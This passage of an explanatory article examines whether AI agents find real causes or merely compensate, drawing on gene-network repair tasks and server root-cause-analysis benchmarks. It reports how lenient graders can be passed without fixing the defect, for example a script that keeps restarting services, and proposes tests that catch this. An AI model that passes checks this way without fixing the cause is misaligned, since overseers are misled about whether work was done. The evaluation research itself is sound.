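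An agent can still use a general routine, such as changing each gene in turn and keeping whichever change helps. Unlike a stored response to an error message, this routine adapts to results, but the agent can follow it without knowing what is wrong. The agent's behaviour therefore fits poorly with both simple accounts, that it responds to the cause or that it responds to the symptoms.

An agent can also predict well without finding the cause. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents study measurements of crystals and predict the frequency of a new crystal that obeys the same hidden equations. With only past measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of six-variable cases but scored only 0.47 out of 1 at identifying which variables influenced which. When it could also run experiments, that score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

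There are mathematical results on when success does require a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that does well at every goal in a large class, including goals that require up to *n* steps in sequence. They prove that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error for an outcome with probability *P* is at most

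√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, this is about 0.11. They prove that no such calculation is possible for agents that are optimal only at goals they must reach with their next action. A repair in LUCA is such a goal, since the agent makes one intervention and the scorer looks at the immediate result. The comparison is loose, because the proofs assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, and LUCA hides the genes' activities. Even a complete model of this kind covers only the results of actions, so an agent could have one and still be unable to say which gene had broken.

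### Making a compensating repair fail

To judge an agent's diagnosis by its repair, an experimenter needs a test that a repair will fail if it only compensates for the fault. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) suggests testing under changed conditions. It proves that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes repairs, but the same kind of test can be applied to them.

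*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. Its agents decide how to protect a drone's components, test designs on up to 200 drones, and submit one design for a fleet of 1,000, with a report explaining it. In some versions, a working antenna reveals the drone to enemies, so the drones that return tend to have damaged antennas. This tempts the agent to strengthen the antenna, which is the wrong part. Of 30 models, the best kept 68.0% of its drones, compared with a possible 78% to 85%. Most designs that passed the required survival rate came from trial and error, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. But of the four qualities scored in the reports, only causal reasoning predicted how well a design carried over from the trials to the final fleet.

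LUCA's repair score is lenient because it counts only whether the abnormal traits recover. An intervention that fixes one trait but damages another can still score 100%. Subtracting points for new damage would catch some compensating repairs, but not those that leave other traits unchanged.

Testing the repaired network under new conditions would catch more, but LUCA's existing interventions aren't suited to this. Boosting G018 only replaces a gene stuck at zero with one stuck at the maximum. The experimenter would need to add an action that releases a stuck gene and lets it respond normally again. Suppose the invented network also has a signal that normally raises G012 to 0.6, so the trait should be about 0.7 while the signal is on. Suppose also that a boosted G018 holds G012 at zero even when the signal is on. The table compares three repairs when G018 is stuck low.

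| Repair | Trait at first (should be 0.5) | With the signal on (should be 0.7) | After the agent's intervention ends (should be 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence G012 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Boost G018 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Release G018 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

All three repairs pass LUCA's current test, which only requires the trait to be between 0.35 and 0.65 at first. Only the release passes the other two tests. Releasing G012 would do nothing, because it was never stuck. If the agent had only one attempt, or were penalized for each wrong one, it would have to identify the faulty gene. Otherwise it could release all 20 genes in turn.

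The last column of the table follows a design from medicine. *Disease modification and Neuroprotection in neurodegenerative disorders* describes trials in which doctors stop a drug and see whether patients decline to the level of those who never received it. They do if the drug only relieved symptoms, but not if it changed the course of the disease.

Knowing the cause can help a great deal in real repair work. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) reports that five software-repair agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 48.5% of faults on their own and 70.9% when given an explanation of how the fault arose. A software fix usually has to pass many tests, which probably leaves less room for compensation than three traits do.

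A compensating repair isn't always a mistake. Ünlü, Pons and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of suppressor mutations that rescue human genetic defects*, searched 2,400 papers and found 476 cases in which a change in one human gene offsets the harm from a defect in another. Such cases can point to treatments, which can help a patient even if they leave the original defect in place. An experimenter who wants to penalize compensation should therefore tell the agent that the repair has to last or work under other conditions.

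A compensating repair may also keep working under new conditions. In *Genetic suppression interactions are highly conserved across genetically diverse yeast isolates*, Paltenghi and van Leeuwen (2025) tested mutations that compensate for a defective gene in three genetically diverse yeasts. Most of the compensation carried over. In a simulated network, the experimenter can calculate beforehand which repairs fail under which conditions, and use only networks where every compensating repair fails at least once.

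## Server incidents that share symptoms

In the invented gene network, a fault in G018 appeared as high activity in G012. Server faults spread in a similar way. A large website usually consists of many small programs, or *services*, that call one another over a network. In an online shop, the web page may call a checkout service, which calls a payment service, which reads from a database. If the database's disk slows down, payment waits for the database, checkout waits for payment, and the first alarm may be about the web page. *Root-cause analysis* means tracing such an alarm back to the fault that started it.

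Different faults can set off the same alarm. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of incidents at Meta in which services suddenly rejected requests and their processes kept stopping. The possible causes included a failure in another service, test traffic, a software change and requests in an incompatible format. Each required different evidence and a different remedy. Engineers could reuse tests from earlier incidents, but they could not assume the cause was the same.

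*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that suggests a good pair for a swap test. A service with a low memory limit kept crashing because the database had the wrong password, so the service couldn't log in. A memory shortage could also cause the crashes, but the fix would then be to raise the limit. The agents had evidence that a basic network connection to the database worked while the service's own connection failed, which a memory shortage would not explain. Agents often blamed memory anyway, including one that had mentioned the password several times as a possible cause.

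### Naming a fault after its most prominent symptom

In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 375 recorded incidents from three demonstration systems with 12, 15 and 64 services. Each incident had one of five faults: a processor, memory or disk fault, network delay, or lost packets. The agents had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, using measurements such as processor load and response time.

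The strongest of four models, Qwen3.7-Plus, worked with eight sets of tools. With only Python, it named the right service in 85.4% of cases and the right type of fault in 41.4%. With all 24 tools, which could look up measurements, flag unusual ones and rank the likely sources, it named the right service in 78.0% of cases and the right type of fault in 49.0%. Guessing would get the type of fault right 20% of the time.

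When the agent blamed the wrong service, it had considered the right one in 84% to 95% of cases. Luo and colleagues conclude that most of these errors arose in the final decision, not in the search. This is a weak test, because a service counted as considered if it merely appeared in the agent's written reasoning or in its input to a tool. Firmer evidence comes from runs in which the agent used a tool that ranked the likely sources. The tool's first ranking put the right service on top in more than 80% of these runs, and the agent rejected correct suggestions more often than it corrected wrong ones.

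Even in runs where Qwen3.7-Plus found the right service, it named the right type of fault 55.7% of the time with all the tools and 45.9% with Python alone. According to Luo and colleagues, agents tend to label a fault by its most prominent symptom. As a fault spreads, high processor load and slow responses stand out whatever the original problem was.

The table shows how often the agent identified each type of fault. The figures for processor faults follow from the published averages because the five types were equally common.

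| Fault | Python only | All 24 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | about 93% | about 87% |
| Memory | 28.9% | 77.8% |
| Disk | 0% | 29.8% |
| Network delay | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| Lost packets | under 1% | under 1% |

An agent that called every fault either "processor" or "delay", and identified every fault of those two types correctly, would score 40% overall. The agent with Python scored 41.4%, so it may have used "delay" as a default name for anything slow. Its 84.4% score on delays is therefore weak evidence that it could recognize a delay.

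This probably explains why more evidence helped with some faults and hurt with others. A memory or disk fault can leave its own trace, such as unusual memory use in the faulty service. The agent with Python had the same data but misdiagnosed most of these faults as processor faults. Tools that scan all the measurements made the memory and disk traces easier to notice. A network delay shows up mainly as slow responses, which the other faults also cause, so the same tools can draw attention to an unrelated memory reading instead of the correct answer.

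In one incident with a delay in the login service, the ranking tool correctly put that service first, but another tool flagged a memory reading in the payment service. The agent found nothing wrong with the login service's processor or memory, dismissed its slow responses as a side effect, and blamed the payment service.

The agent sometimes rejected the ranking tool's suggestion and switched to the service with the most unusual readings. The switch was right in 79% of cases in one of the three systems, but in only 5% in the other two. An agent that always chooses the service with the most unusual readings can therefore seem good at diagnosis if it is tested on only one system.

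The agent also tended to look for support for its theory instead of testing it. One tool collected only evidence in favour of whichever service the agent suspected, so it could not distinguish that service from other possible causes. When the agent suspected the wrong service, it kept that suspicion after 83% of its calls to this tool.

Not all the errors show poor reasoning. Luo and colleagues write that the agents had to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If so, no agent could have chosen reliably. That may be true of lost packets, because the agents had no logs or records of individual requests, but it can't be true of most memory faults, since the agent identified 77.8% of them when it had better tools for the same data. For those faults, as in the gene networks, the agent had useful evidence and didn't use it.

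### Early anchoring and narrow search

Clark and colleagues also saw agents settle on the first plausible problem they found. In one incident, the service behind a shop's web page lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Two agents did not inspect that service in any run. One blamed a low memory limit elsewhere, and the other blamed the software that records requests.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in a much larger study, *Beyond Fault Localization*. They gave 500 recorded incidents to each of ten combinations of a model and an agent framework, for 5,000 runs. They also mapped how each fault spread from service to service, so they could tell whether an agent was getting closer to the source. The combinations named the right service in 42.6% to 90.0% of incidents.

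To find out why runs failed, Lu and colleagues classified all 154 failures of one framework, ThinkDepth.ai, with two models. A run could have several problems.

| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an early theory despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Trusted the loudest signal too much | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Never checked the relevant resources or restarts | 34.0% | 63.5% |
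| Misread what a measurement meant, for example by confusing a service with the one that called it | 86.0% | 61.5% |

Failed runs alone can't show that early anchoring causes failure, because an agent that settles early on the right answer counts as a success. Lu and colleagues therefore classified successful runs too, on a second set of incidents. Every type of problem was more common in failed runs, which averaged 3.29 types, compared with 0.71 in successful runs. For anchoring, part of this difference follows from the definition, because an agent whose early theory is correct will meet less evidence against it.

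The evidence on narrow search is stronger, because a model's narrow search predicts which faults it will miss. Qwen checked the resources of a named component, such as its memory, in 16.6% of runs, while Sonnet did so in 82.8%. Qwen diagnosed 75% of resource faults and Sonnet 94%, but they were about equal on faults in web requests, at 88% and 87%. More steps did not make up for a narrow search. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, and Qwen often repeated the same type of query.

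*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in older models. The researchers ran five models on the 335 incidents in OpenRCA, a benchmark of recorded failures from telecom, banking and online-market systems, for a total of 1,675 runs. The models correctly named the faulty component, the time and the reason in only 3.9% to 12.5% of incidents. The researchers then had another model answer yes-or-no questions about each run, and checked its answers. Agents misread the data in 71.2% of runs, skipped relevant components or measurements in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%.

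All five models had high rates of the first two problems, so Kim and colleagues blame the agent framework the models shared. But the models could also share a weakness. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that both the framework and the model matter. Accuracy with the same Qwen model ranged from 42.6% to 79.6% across nine frameworks, and switching from Qwen to Sonnet within one framework raised it from 79.2% to 90.0%.

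Both groups also tried to correct these problems. Kim and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to state a theory for each kind of measurement. It searched more widely but misread the data about as often as before. Lu and colleagues added a summary of the available data and two rounds of self-checking, which raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations they tested. In one incident, a disk fault in a storage server showed up only as slow responses elsewhere. The original agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy, while the agent with the added checks traced the fault to the storage server. But the share of runs with misread measurements went from 11.8% to 13.6%. It seems easier to make these agents search more widely than to make them interpret the data correctly.

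### From a correct diagnosis to a remedy

In all three of these studies, the agents investigated somebody else's failure from stored records and finished by writing a diagnosis. They could not change the system to tell one possible cause from another, for example by restarting one service to see whether the others recovered. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another benchmark with preserved evidence, explicitly excludes live repairs. The results are evidence about the diagnosis an obstacle-swap test requires, but not about whether an agent would match its remedy to the cause.

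A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to the right remedy. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, collected 302 incidents with eight types of fault from a demonstration shop. Systems had to diagnose the fault in each incident and choose an action and a target. Even when they correctly named both the service and the fault, they chose an invalid remedy in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the method. One such error is restarting a service that can't look up other services' addresses, when the lookup itself needs repair.

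Some of these plans had an invalid structure, so not every error shows poor judgement. Qi and colleagues also replayed one system's proposed remedies on live servers. In 146 of the 302 incidents, the remedy was valid and the service recovered. But Qi and colleagues created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection tool. Clark and colleagues object that such tools create symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only real repair is to turn the tool off.

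An agent that knows where a fault is may still try several wrong repairs. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes two live runs in which a service was running the wrong version of its software and needed the previous one restored. One agent restored it three minutes after the fault began. The other also identified the affected service, but it tried two ineffective settings and a change that the system rejected before restoring the old version, too late to count. The runs used different agents and applications, so they don't show what caused the difference.

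### Live repairs and matched symptoms

Several benchmarks let agents repair running systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best known ones judge success: AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, ITBench if the alarm has stopped, and SREGym if the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

An agent can meet the first two standards while ignoring the cause. According to Clark and colleagues, a script that keeps restarting services can pass eight of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. Fu and colleagues therefore restart the affected service after the agent finishes and check that the repair lasts. A repair also fails if it damages protected data or goes beyond the permitted changes. The best agent passed 64.3% of trials on their 20 tasks.

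None of these benchmarks appears to compare repairs across faults with deliberately matched symptoms. Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks on features such as whether they check repairs, grade diagnoses or include cases with no fault, but not on whether they match symptoms. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) comes fairly close for diagnosis. Its nine invented incidents all happen in the same system, and the possible culprits look alike except for written notes, which might, for example, mention a database upgrade that nobody checked. But the incident report also changes between incidents, and the agents don't repair anything.

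SREGym contains something like a cause-fixed swap. Clark and colleagues ran the same 90 problems with and without small unrelated disturbances, such as a brief network delay, which changed what the agents saw but not the fault they had to repair. All four combinations of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults with the disturbances. The diagnosis rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, but its repair rate barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.3%. Two other combinations also repaired about as many faults with the disturbances as without them. The repair rate for the fourth, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, and it often ran out of time when there were disturbances. These are success rates, so they don't show whether an agent chose the same remedy both times.

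Repair rates could stay steady because agents can repair a system after a wrong diagnosis, as they did in the gene networks. In SREGym, agents succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Some matched a familiar symptom to a fix that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. The higher success rate after a correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the diagnosis helped, since faults that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair.

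The wrong password and the memory shortage could supply the missing swap, in which the cause changes but the symptoms stay the same. In both trials, the service would crash at startup, set off the same alarm and have the same memory limit. In one trial, the service would need more memory than the limit allows. In the other, it would have enough memory but the wrong password. Raising the limit would fix only the first problem, correcting the password would fix only the second, and restarting the service would fix neither.

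The experimenter would have to confirm that the alarms match and that the agent can find out which fault occurred, for example by trying to log in to the database. The score should also penalize unnecessary changes, so that an agent can't pass both trials by raising the limit and resetting the password every time.
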